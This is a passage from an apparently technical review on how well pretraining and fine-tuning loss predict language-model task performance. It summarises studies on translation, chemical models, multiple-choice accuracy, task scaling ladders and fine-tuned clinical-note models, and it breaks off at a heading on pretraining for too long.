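When models were pretrained on equal amounts of English and French, their loss and BLEU score on English-to-French translation both improved steadily with more pretraining data. When they were pretrained on English alone, loss kept falling, but BLEU began to fluctuate and sometimes fell. BLEU's brevity penalty was never the cause, so the word choice in the translations must have been worse. Loss and BLEU diverged in this way when the fine-tuning set had 42 million or 210 million tokens. Pretraining made little difference when fine-tuning used all 21 billion tokens of translation data.

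Isik and colleagues don't explain exactly how the two measures diverge, but an invented example shows one way. Suppose a translation has two words. Model A gives the right word a probability of 0.40 both times, and no other word gets more than 0.35. Its average loss is 0.92 nats. Model B gives the right first word 0.90 and the right second word 0.30, but gives a wrong second word 0.50. Its average loss is lower, at 0.65 nats. If each model writes its likeliest word, A gets both right and B gets one wrong. In a longer translation, the mistake can also lead to others, because B has to continue from its own wrong word, whereas the loss calculation always uses the correct preceding words.

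To measure how well pretraining text suits a translation task, the researchers proposed an alignment score:

A = P_s · P_d + 0.7 · P_s + 0.8 · P_d

P_s and P_d are the shares of the pretraining text in the source and destination languages. For English to French, the even mixture scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7, and German alone 0. BLEU stopped improving reliably after pretraining on English, German or Romanian alone, but not on French alone, so text in the language the model has to write seems to matter most. However, a low score does not reliably predict that translation will stop improving, since English-to-German translation kept improving after pretraining only on French or only on Romanian, both of which score 0.

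In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found a similar problem with much smaller models. They trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, again by hiding some symbols and having the models fill them in. They then tested how well the models predicted 36 molecular properties, either after fine-tuning or with a linear probe.

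Increasing model size, data or training time always lowered pretraining loss, but the effect on performance depended on which was increased. Across seven model sizes, from 60,000 to 204 million parameters, lower loss usually went with better predictions. More data helped at first, but the gains shrank or reversed beyond 2.7 billion tokens. Longer training was the least useful of the three. Across 17 checkpoints of a 5-million-parameter model, 26 of the 36 tasks had a negative Spearman ρ between loss and linear-probe performance. Lower was better on both measures, so a negative ρ means that predictions tended to get worse as loss fell. Average performance peaked before the model had read all its data once. After fine-tuning, performance leveled off early instead of declining.

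Loss on the molecules in the tests also kept falling, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain this. The models got better at filling in symbols, which is evidently different from learning what determines a molecule's properties. Sagawa and Kojima suspect that long training fits the models too closely to filling in symbols. Flatness didn't consistently predict performance either. The trace of the Hessian, which is lower when the loss surface is flatter, fell steadily during training, but its correlation with fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive depending on the task.

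### Models from different developers

Comparing models from different developers combines most of these problems, because the models differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and training method all at once. Many also go through post-training, such as reinforcement learning on math problems, which can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting web pages. This probably explains much of the low average ρ of 0.36 that Patel and colleagues found for web-text loss. Their 18 reasoning models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.54 across six benchmarks covering competition math, science, programming and professional knowledge.

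They got much better rankings by looking at how each model reads a good solution to a problem. Three strong open models wrote the solutions. The model being ranked then reads each solution without writing anything, and at every token the researchers record ten statistics. These include the loss, whether the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest, and how spread out the model's probabilities are. They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain:

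Φ = Σ (m_t · w_t) / Σ w_t

Here m_t is the statistic at token t and w_t is its weight. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 numbers for each model on each benchmark, and the final score is a weighted sum of them. The researchers choose the coefficients of this sum using pairs of models with known benchmark results, adding a penalty whenever the stronger model's score isn't better than the other's by a clear margin.

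To test the method, they fitted it on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two, for all 15 possible splits. For each split, they drew a random 60% of the 18 models 20 times, fitted the method on each draw, and then ranked all 18. The average ρ was 0.81. The best single statistic, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. Using more relevant text was not enough by itself, since rBridge, an older method that computes a weighted loss on expert solutions, reached only 0.33.

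The comparison with web-text loss is somewhat unfair, because the new method is fitted to benchmark scores and the loss is not. Most of the models in each test were also used to fit the formula, through their scores on the other four benchmarks. A model that is good at one reasoning benchmark is usually good at others, so the formula could partly reflect which models are strong in general. Patel and colleagues report similar trends when they fit it on fewer models and hold out three benchmarks, which is reassuring. A stricter test would rank only models that were not used in the fitting.

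They also tried single statistics on two problems where the models have more in common. For choosing among 25 training collections, one statistic computed on very small models ordered over 85% of pairs the same way as the scores of 1-billion-parameter models. In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, they used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy on ten tasks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from web-text loss, though loss predicted better on three of the ten tasks. The best statistic differed from problem to problem, so a developer would still need some benchmark results to choose one.

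## Why is accuracy on a single task harder to predict than loss?

Loss on general text usually falls smoothly as models grow, while accuracy on a single task can jump, stall or drop. For multiple-choice tasks, this is in large part because accuracy depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, which loss does not measure. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by tracing the calculation of accuracy step by step.

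### From probabilities to right answers

The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is the total loss on that answer with its sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. Researchers then restrict the comparison to the listed options:

share of the correct answer = p(correct) / (sum of p over all listed options)

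Finally, they mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and the model gives the correct one, A, a probability of 0.4. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the model could be right or wrong, depending on where the other 0.6 goes. The first two rows of the next table are their example, and the other two extend it.

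| A (correct) | B | C | D | Loss on A (nats) | Share of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 40% | right |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 40% | wrong |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 73% | right |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.61 | 40% | right |

The first two models have the same loss and the same share but different results. The last model has a far higher loss because it gives little probability to any of the options, but it still gets the question right. With four options, a share above 50% always means a right answer and a share below 25% always means a wrong one. In between, the result depends on the most likely wrong option's share.

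Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families, with sizes from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores at each step from log-probability to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models, so it left the rank correlations unchanged. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

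Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The correlations weakened in the expected order in at least 82% of the comparisons with Pearson r, 86% with Spearman ρ and 90% with Kendall τ.

Some of the drop in the last step occurs because a right-or-wrong score has only two values, so it can't correlate perfectly with compute across many models. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, ρ is 0.58, even though nothing about the result is irregular. The restriction to the listed options is better evidence that predictability is lost, because the correlations still fell sharply there even though a share can take any value between 0 and 1.

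Smoother scoring doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score also changes gradually, but its formula uses the shares, so it depends on the wrong options too. In the experiments, its correlations with compute were about as weak as those of the shares.

Averaging over a whole test helps less than you might expect. A model whose probabilities matched the first row of the table on all 100 questions of a test would score 100%, and one whose probabilities matched the second row would score 0%. Yet both would give the correct answer an average probability of 0.4 and the wrong options a combined average of 0.6. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would therefore need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows. But among cases with the same probability on the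 correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option, but leave open whether these trends would extrapolate.

This explanation covers only tasks with listed options. It doesn't apply to GSM8K or HumanEval, where the model has to write its own answer.

### Irregular tasks

Lourie and colleagues looked at how often accuracy on a single task follows a predictable curve. They took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and sorted the tasks by how performance changed with validation loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably, meaning that performance lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 showed one of five patterns:

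| Pattern | Performance as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction along the way |
| Noisy | improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | has no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve |

These patterns are compatible with the finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that models trained on one fixed collection of text tend to have similar abilities at the same loss, even when they differ in size, length of training or architecture. However, the curve relating loss to score varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks it changes direction. Once developers have trained models down to a given loss, they can use the curve to estimate the score of other models at that loss, but predicting scores at lower losses is much harder.

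A curve that closely fits early checkpoints can still predict final accuracy poorly. Patel and colleagues used web-text loss from early in a long training run to predict final accuracy on ten tasks. Their HellaSwag curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the early checkpoints but missed the final accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. On ARC-Easy, the same method missed by only 0.1 points. The average error over the ten tasks was 5.9 points, slightly worse than the 5.5 points from a curve that used only the number of training steps.

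The figure of 39% depends partly on judgment. Lourie and colleagues state no numerical cutoff for a close fit, and if they had put five more tasks in the predictable group, it would have contained half of all the tasks. The classification of the breakthrough tasks is also debatable. An S-shaped curve is regular, and someone who expects loss thresholds of the kind Du and colleagues describe might call these tasks predictable. But this distinction makes little difference to forecasting if all the available models are on the flat part of the curve.

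The result also depends on the models and the tasks. Many of the models that Gadre and colleagues trained were small, so a hard task could look trendless or noisy because most of the models were guessing. The steadily rising accuracy curves in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* come only from tasks on which the models did better than guessing. I would treat 39% as describing only one collection of experiments. It is still good evidence that a developer shouldn't assume a smooth curve for a new task, since the irregular tasks include well-known benchmarks.

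### Changing the validation text or the test

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse which training dataset looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using HellaSwag and CoQA, a task in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. They measured validation loss either on held-out C4 text or on code in 100 programming languages.

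| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | no difference | C4 models look better |
| CoQA | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

The two columns use the same task scores but differ in which models count as having equal loss. RedPajama contains source code and C4 has very little, so a C4 model probably has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach a given loss on code. The extra size or training would also help it answer questions in English. The result of comparing training collections at matched loss therefore depends as much on the validation text as on the collections.

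The details of the test matter too. Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues both trained models on C4, and their evaluations shared ten tasks. To plot both sets of results against the same loss, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 of Magnusson and colleagues' checkpoints, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training datasets and eight points in training.

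Three tasks, including CommonsenseQA and MMLU, behaved differently in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues' results but changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results. The two groups used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options, which raises the score expected from guessing. MMLU scores improved in both sets of results, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

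BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, appeared trendless in the results of Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of losses among the models tested. The trend was easier to see in the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range. A task can therefore appear trendless because of which models were tested, which is another reason to be careful with the count of 18 out of 46.

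An irregular curve can also come from a mistake in the test. Lourie and colleagues left out Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, because the evaluation software in at least some of Gadre and colleagues' experiments had an incorrect answer key. They suggest that better ways of measuring and fitting may eventually make these curves more reliable. They recommend that, until then, developers check whether the curve is predictable in their own setup before relying on it.

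### Predicting task loss first

Predicting the task loss first and then converting it to accuracy can improve forecasts for single tasks. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

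They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data as the two targets. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the targets. They measured task loss in bits per byte.

The first step predicts task loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with the same form of equation that Hoffmann and colleagues used for general loss:

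L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The second step converts task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The researchers fit both sets of constants separately for each task. When k is negative, accuracy is close to b at high loss and approaches a + b as loss falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest. They fit this second curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder, after smoothing out some of the noise and dropping the first tenth of each run. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible on tasks where all the small models do badly.

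The same error in predicted loss can cause a large or small error in predicted accuracy, depending on the actual loss. Take an invented task with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = −8 and L₀ = 0.8. If the predicted loss is 0.05 too low, the predicted accuracy will be about 7 points too high when the actual loss is 0.8, but only about 1 point too high when it is 1.2.

The two-step forecasts had an average error of 3.8 percentage points for the 7B model and 4.2 points for the 13B model. They were much more accurate than a single equation that predicted accuracy directly from N and D, which missed by more than 30 points on average. The next table gives the errors of the two-step forecasts as a percentage of the true accuracy. PIQA is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

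| Task | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecasts for the first four tasks were within 2 points of the true accuracy.

Bhagia and colleagues got mixed results when they tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, as accuracy does. The prediction error for the 13B model fell from 11.4% to 6.2% on ARC-Easy but rose from 0.7% to 20.2% on MMLU. Such a loss is closer to accuracy, so it might predict accuracy better, but it may also be harder to predict from small models, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues give.

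General loss sometimes predicted accuracy better than task loss. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on C4, the prediction error for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the error for the 13B model on MMLU grew from 0.7% to 5.0%. They still recommend task loss as the default, because MMLU and HellaSwag give more trustworthy results, having many more questions than the other tasks. They also warn that C4 may not suit tasks in unfamiliar domains.

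To identify unreliable forecasts in advance, Bhagia and colleagues propose checking how much the task loss of the largest ladder model fluctuates over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, including two they had excluded from the main results as too noisy, this fluctuation had a Pearson r of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, r over the other nine tasks is only about 0.33, so fluctuation is a less reliable warning than the ten-task correlation suggests.

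The method also has a narrower scope than the table might suggest. In these tests, the researchers compute the model's loss on each answer separately, without showing it the list of options, and take the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the more familiar format, the model reads all the options and picks a letter. Models generally can't do this better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion is little help in predicting accuracy in that format. Forecasts from the same ladder had larger errors for a 32-billion-parameter model, although the noisier tasks were again harder to predict.

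### Using more than the average loss

Averaging the loss over a whole text discards information. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts nearly every token moderately well and the other predicts most tokens very well and a few very badly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to use this lost information. NeuNeu forecasts a partly trained language model's accuracy on a task later in the run, based on its accuracy so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its training data came from 144 public training runs, with 66 tasks each.

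The researchers tested NeuNeu on new training runs, including some from other model families. Given the accuracies from the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that converts average validation loss to accuracy. NeuNeu's forecasts correctly identified the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve and 50% for guessing.

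The individual token losses account for only about 10% of this reduction in error, or roughly 0.16 points averaged over the tasks. A version of the network given past accuracies but no losses achieved the other 90%. The token losses helped more on some tasks than others. On HellaSwag, adding them cut the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points. Adding the average loss instead gave no overall benefit and made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks.

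The comparison with the S-shaped curve gives each method an advantage. The researchers gave the curve the true average loss at every later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would not have, but not the new run's early accuracies, which turned out to be the most useful information. Because NeuNeu needs those early accuracies, it can forecast the rest of a run that has already started but can't replace a forecast made before training. Some tasks remained difficult, and NeuNeu's average error on BoolQ was still 5.3 points.

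Another approach keeps the average loss but measures it on better text. For *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) built validation sets for six areas of ability, including knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning. For each area, a language model extracted the main concepts from benchmark questions, and a search tool found web pages about them. Another model removed irrelevant pages, and a language model rewrote the rest as explanations and new practice questions. This produced about 86,000 texts.

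The researchers measured the loss of 14 open models on these texts and fitted an S-shaped curve to their average benchmark scores in each area. The mean squared error over all settings was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. These errors are for models used in the fit, so forecasts for new models could be less accurate.

Sun and colleagues compared the new loss with ordinary validation loss on three models they had trained with different architectures and data. In their plots, ordinary loss did not follow one curve across the three models, but loss on the new texts came much closer. Three models are too few to estimate how large the gain would be elsewhere. In another test, they changed the data mix halfway through a 2-trillion-token training run. The relationship between loss and benchmark scores shifted abruptly at that point for ordinary loss but stayed consistent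 for the new loss.

They also tested simpler validation texts on the knowledge benchmarks. The typical error was 8.5 points for the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in, 4.8 for the retrieved web pages and 2.6 for the rewritten texts. Loss on the filled-in questions is similar to task loss, which worked well for Bhagia and colleagues on knowledge questions. The results may differ because Bhagia and colleagues compared models with the same training data, whereas these models came from several developers and may have had very different exposure to the benchmarks.

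Some of the improvement might come from how Sun and colleagues set up the problem. They predict an average over two or three benchmarks in each area, which is easier than predicting a single task. They also drew the concepts for the validation texts from the same benchmarks that supply the scores, so the method could be partly tailored to those benchmarks. Finally, they measured loss per token without correcting for different tokenizers, so some differences between model families may be artifacts.

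### When small models score near zero

None of this helps much if every affordable model scores close to zero, because almost any curve fits those scores. For example, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

The most recent remedy is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the full text with some words hidden. Small models could then solve some of the problems, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became more complete. The researchers fitted one equation to all the results:

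accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. F is the score of models that can't do the task, and a and b are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped part. The formula adds the terms for compute and hints, so a hint has the same effect as a certain amount of extra compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

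Across five model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve based on compute or size and fitted to the same models without hints. Because that curve didn't use loss, the comparison doesn't directly measure the improvement over predicting from loss. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and only one of the five families was designed for studying scale. For that family, the researchers used a variant in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. The average error was 3.3 points when they trained most sizes several times with different random seeds, but 10.2 points with the single original run at each size.

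## Does fine-tuning loss predict the quality of the fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning loss predicts fairly well how versions of one model will rank in quality if they were trained on the same dataset with the same method. It predicts rankings less well across methods and model families, and the model with the lowest loss after one stage of training is often not the best after the next.

Developers usually compute fine-tuning loss only on the answers, not on the preceding questions or instructions, which makes it a kind of task loss. But a medical summary or a reply to a customer can be worded well in many ways, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the wording in the data, so lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better writing.

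### Fifteen models that write clinical notes

O'Neill and Kirkby (2025), in *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks*, studied a task of this kind, writing clinical notes. They fine-tuned five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,293, 2,586 or 4,673 examples, for 15 runs in all. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

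W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the correction. With r = 64, as in this study, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 0.5 million new parameters instead of 16.8 million.

AI judges then passed or failed each note on points such as correct terminology, completeness and the absence of invented facts. O'Neill and Kirkby had tuned the prompts so that the judges would agree with the customer's medical team.

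Across the 15 runs, final training loss and average pass rate had a Pearson r of −0.86. A straight line therefore accounts for 74% of the variation in pass rate (this share is R², the square of r). On that line, each 0.1 drop in loss corresponds to an 18.5 percentage point rise in pass rate. Separate lines for the three dataset sizes fit better, with R² of 0.904, 0.930 and 0.978.

Those three figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each line has only five points, too few to estimate R² precisely. The five models also differ in size, so the correlation can't separate the effect of loss from that of size. The lines had different slopes and intercepts, so the same loss went with different pass rates depending on how much data a model had trained on.

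One pair of runs shows that the overall line is only a rough fit. When the 14-billion-parameter model trained on 4,673 examples instead of 2,586, its training loss rose from 0.238 to 0.265. On the line, that increase corresponds to a drop of about 5 points in the pass rate, but the pass rate fell by only 0.7 points, from 39.8% to 39.1%. O'Neill and Kirkby suspect an unlucky run. The two losses also may not be fully comparable, because they come from different training sets.

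The choice of judge barely changed the correlation with loss, which was −0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.87 for GPT-5 mini, even though their average pass rates were 26.7% and 9.5%. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. But both judges scored the same 15 models, so the second correlation is not a separate test of whether loss predicts quality.

O'Neill and Kirkby work at Baseten, which sells fine-tuning and model hosting, and they recommend using loss to avoid constantly running expensive evaluations. They report that the pattern also held with up to a million examples and 235 billion parameters, in legal and insurance work as well as medicine, but they give no data. They warn that careless judge prompts destroy the correlation, and ask whether a judge whose scores don't follow loss is measuring anything meaningful. Rejecting such judges for that reason would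 be circular, because only judges that agree with loss would remain.

### A larger test on four tasks

Baseten published a much larger study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in September 2026. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customers' tasks (support, leasing, security and docs). Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, and varied the learning rate and batch size. They measured each model's loss on 200 held-out examples per task, and GPT-5.5 graded the model's own answers to the same prompts.

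This gave 220 scored runs. Scores and losses are on different scales for each task, so the researchers converted each one to its distance from the average for that model and task, in standard deviations. They then calculated Spearman's ρ separately for each of the four combinations of model and training method. It was negative in all four, from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA, so runs with lower loss tended to give better answers.

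Splitting the results by task gives 16 smaller groups, and 14 of them follow the general pattern. The two exceptions were Qwen with full fine-tuning on leasing and on support, where ρ was about +0.13. Each has only eight runs with similar losses, so they are weak evidence against the pattern.

The researchers also excluded four LoRA runs on docs because the models often generated text without stopping. All four used a learning rate of 10⁻³, which the study recommends for LoRA because it gives the best validation loss. If these runs also had low losses, excluding them makes loss look like a better predictor of quality than it is.

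The results support O'Neill and Kirkby's main claim with many more runs, and with validation loss instead of training loss, but they also narrow it. The grid compares training settings at a single model size, so it can justify using loss to choose a learning rate but provides little evidence about using it to choose between a 4-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model. Loss is also an unreliable way to choose between model families. Among nine models tested before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades.

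Comparing training methods by loss is also risky. In all 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning had the same validation loss as LoRA or a slightly lower one. But in a separate experiment with several passes over the data, LoRA's judged scores were as good as full fine-tuning's or better. Switching to the Muon optimizer lowered validation loss on all four tasks, by up to 0.012 nats, without a clear change in judged quality.

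The way Baseten made the training data also makes loss more likely to correlate with measured quality. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. Baseten then used the same evaluation to judge the fine-tuned models. A model with low loss gives high probability to answers that have already passed this evaluation, so a correlation between loss and the judge's scores is less surprising than it would be if people had written the answers. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not independent of the training data.

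They also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³ at every size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, five times the rate that O'Neill and Kirkby used for their 15 clinical-note models. Those models may therefore have stopped well short of their best loss, especially the ones with the least data, which trained for the fewest steps.

### Does flatness add anything?

Liu and colleagues had argued that among models with the same pretraining loss, those at flatter minima do better on tasks. O'Neill and colleagues checked whether flatness also helps to rank fine-tuned models. The trace of the Hessian is too expensive to compute directly at this scale, so they estimated it from an identity:

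Tr(H) = average of ‖∇ log p(token)‖²

Here the tokens come from the model's own predictions, and ‖∇ log p(token)‖ is the length of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the trained parameters. Because probabilities always sum to 1, their second derivatives sum to 0 and vanish from the average. The identity is exact only when the model's predictions match the data.

Flatness was a weaker predictor than loss for every combination of model and method. For Llama with full fine-tuning, sharper models even tended to score higher. Flatness did somewhat better among pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other. The flatter run scored higher in 57% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the model and method. The strongest result was 17 of 22 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.008. That p-value overstates the evidence because this is the best of several results and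 one run can appear in more than one pair.

Flatness may be more informative about what a model retains from before fine-tuning. Across eight models, four trained with Muon and four with the standard optimizer, the flatter ones tended to do better on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval score had a correlation of −0.71 with the trace and −0.36 with loss, though eight models are too few to establish much.

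### Repeated passes over the data

Validation loss no longer predicted judged quality when O'Neill and colleagues extended training. They trained the two 8-billion-parameter models and a smaller Qwen3 for one, two, four or eight passes over the same 5,000 examples. In every case, validation loss reached its minimum by about two passes and then rose, ending 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks, but judged quality didn't fall. The researchers say in one place that the scores held or rose and in another that the scores didn't improve, so any gain was probably small or inconsistent.

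Loss can get worse while the writing stays equally good. Suppose, for example, that a note can begin in two acceptable ways, and each appears in half of the validation examples. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that choice. After too many passes over the training data, it gives one opening 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its average loss rises to 1.20 nats, because the loss is high whenever the reference uses the less likely opening. A judge who reads the model's notes would see no difference in quality.

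The extra training did harm other abilities. IFEval scores fell with more passes in about half the cases. With full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on average.

Validation loss doesn't reliably measure this damage. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-pass run on the support task with a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. The constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14), but also a much lower IFEval score (0.15 versus 0.39) and a lower task score. This is only one comparison.

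Adding new examples was a better use of training time than repeating old ones. Making fewer passes over 10,000 examples instead of more passes over 5,000 lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers often have to choose a pretrained model before they know how well it will fine-tune. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity helps with this choice when all the candidates are the same size. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, learning rate, data mixture and filtering. They then fine-tuned each version on commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory.

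The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs. The version with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 38% when answering with documents and 35% when answering from memory, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The learning rate explains much of this. The study used seven training objectives, including next-token prediction, span corruption (filling in missing stretches of text) and mixtures such as UL2R. For every objective, the highest learning rate gave worse perplexity than the lowest learning rate, but better fine-tuned scores on all three groups of tasks. The next table shows the results for three of the objectives.

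| Objective | Learning rate | Perplexity | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.0001 | 2.53 | 69.8 |
| Next token | 0.001 | 2.58 | 70.9 |
| Span corruption | 0.0001 | 2.65 | 73.6 |
| Span corruption | 0.001 | 3.27 | 75.4 |
| UL2R | 0.0001 | 2.59 | 68.7 |
| UL2R | 0.001 | 2.64 | 74.3 |

The span-corruption model with the higher learning rate had the worst perplexity of all 50 versions and the best commonsense score. Perplexity here measures next-token prediction, which that model's extra training did not include. Perplexity also predicted commonsense scores poorly when the objective and learning rate were the same. In two sets of six models that differed only in their data mixture, it ranked just 11 of 30 pairs correctly on commonsense reasoning.

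Other measurements ordered more pairs correctly. Perplexity on missing stretches of text ordered 61% to 70% of pairs correctly. Accuracy before fine-tuning on document-based questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, ordered 70% to 77% correctly. A classifier that combined five measurements was right for about 75% of pairs of new models, and for about 90% of those with the largest differences in score.

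The exact error rate for perplexity would not carry over to a different set of models. The 1,225 pairs reuse the same 50 models, and 35 of those combine each of the seven objectives with each of five learning rates. Two pairs of supposedly different models also have identical results in every column of the published data, which looks like a copying error. The study is still good evidence that a developer can't assume the model with lower perplexity is better when all the candidates are the same size.

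Later work found similar reversals with ordinary next-token training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate toward the end as usual or keeping it constant. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

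At 8 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a validation loss 0.127 nats above the best alternative, but after fine-tuning the model scored 1.1 points higher on average across three benchmarks. At 1 billion, the loss was 0.071 nats higher and the score was 0.3 points higher, a gain small enough to be noise. When the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, the constant rate still scored 0.7 points higher after fine-tuning.

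Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to flatness. Lowering the learning rate left the models at minima two to three times as sharp, and sharper models did worse after fine-tuning (r = −0.71 across the few schedules they tested at 1 billion parameters). The extra loss may also have been mostly temporary and would have disappeared once the learning rate came down, in which case the model had learned more than its loss indicated.

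Weight decay can cause a reversal too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a validation loss of 2.609 with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Raising weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, respectively, but after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models did noticeably better than the first. Such reversals are exceptions, but they matter because developers normally choose settings like weight decay by pretraining loss.

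### Pretraining for too long

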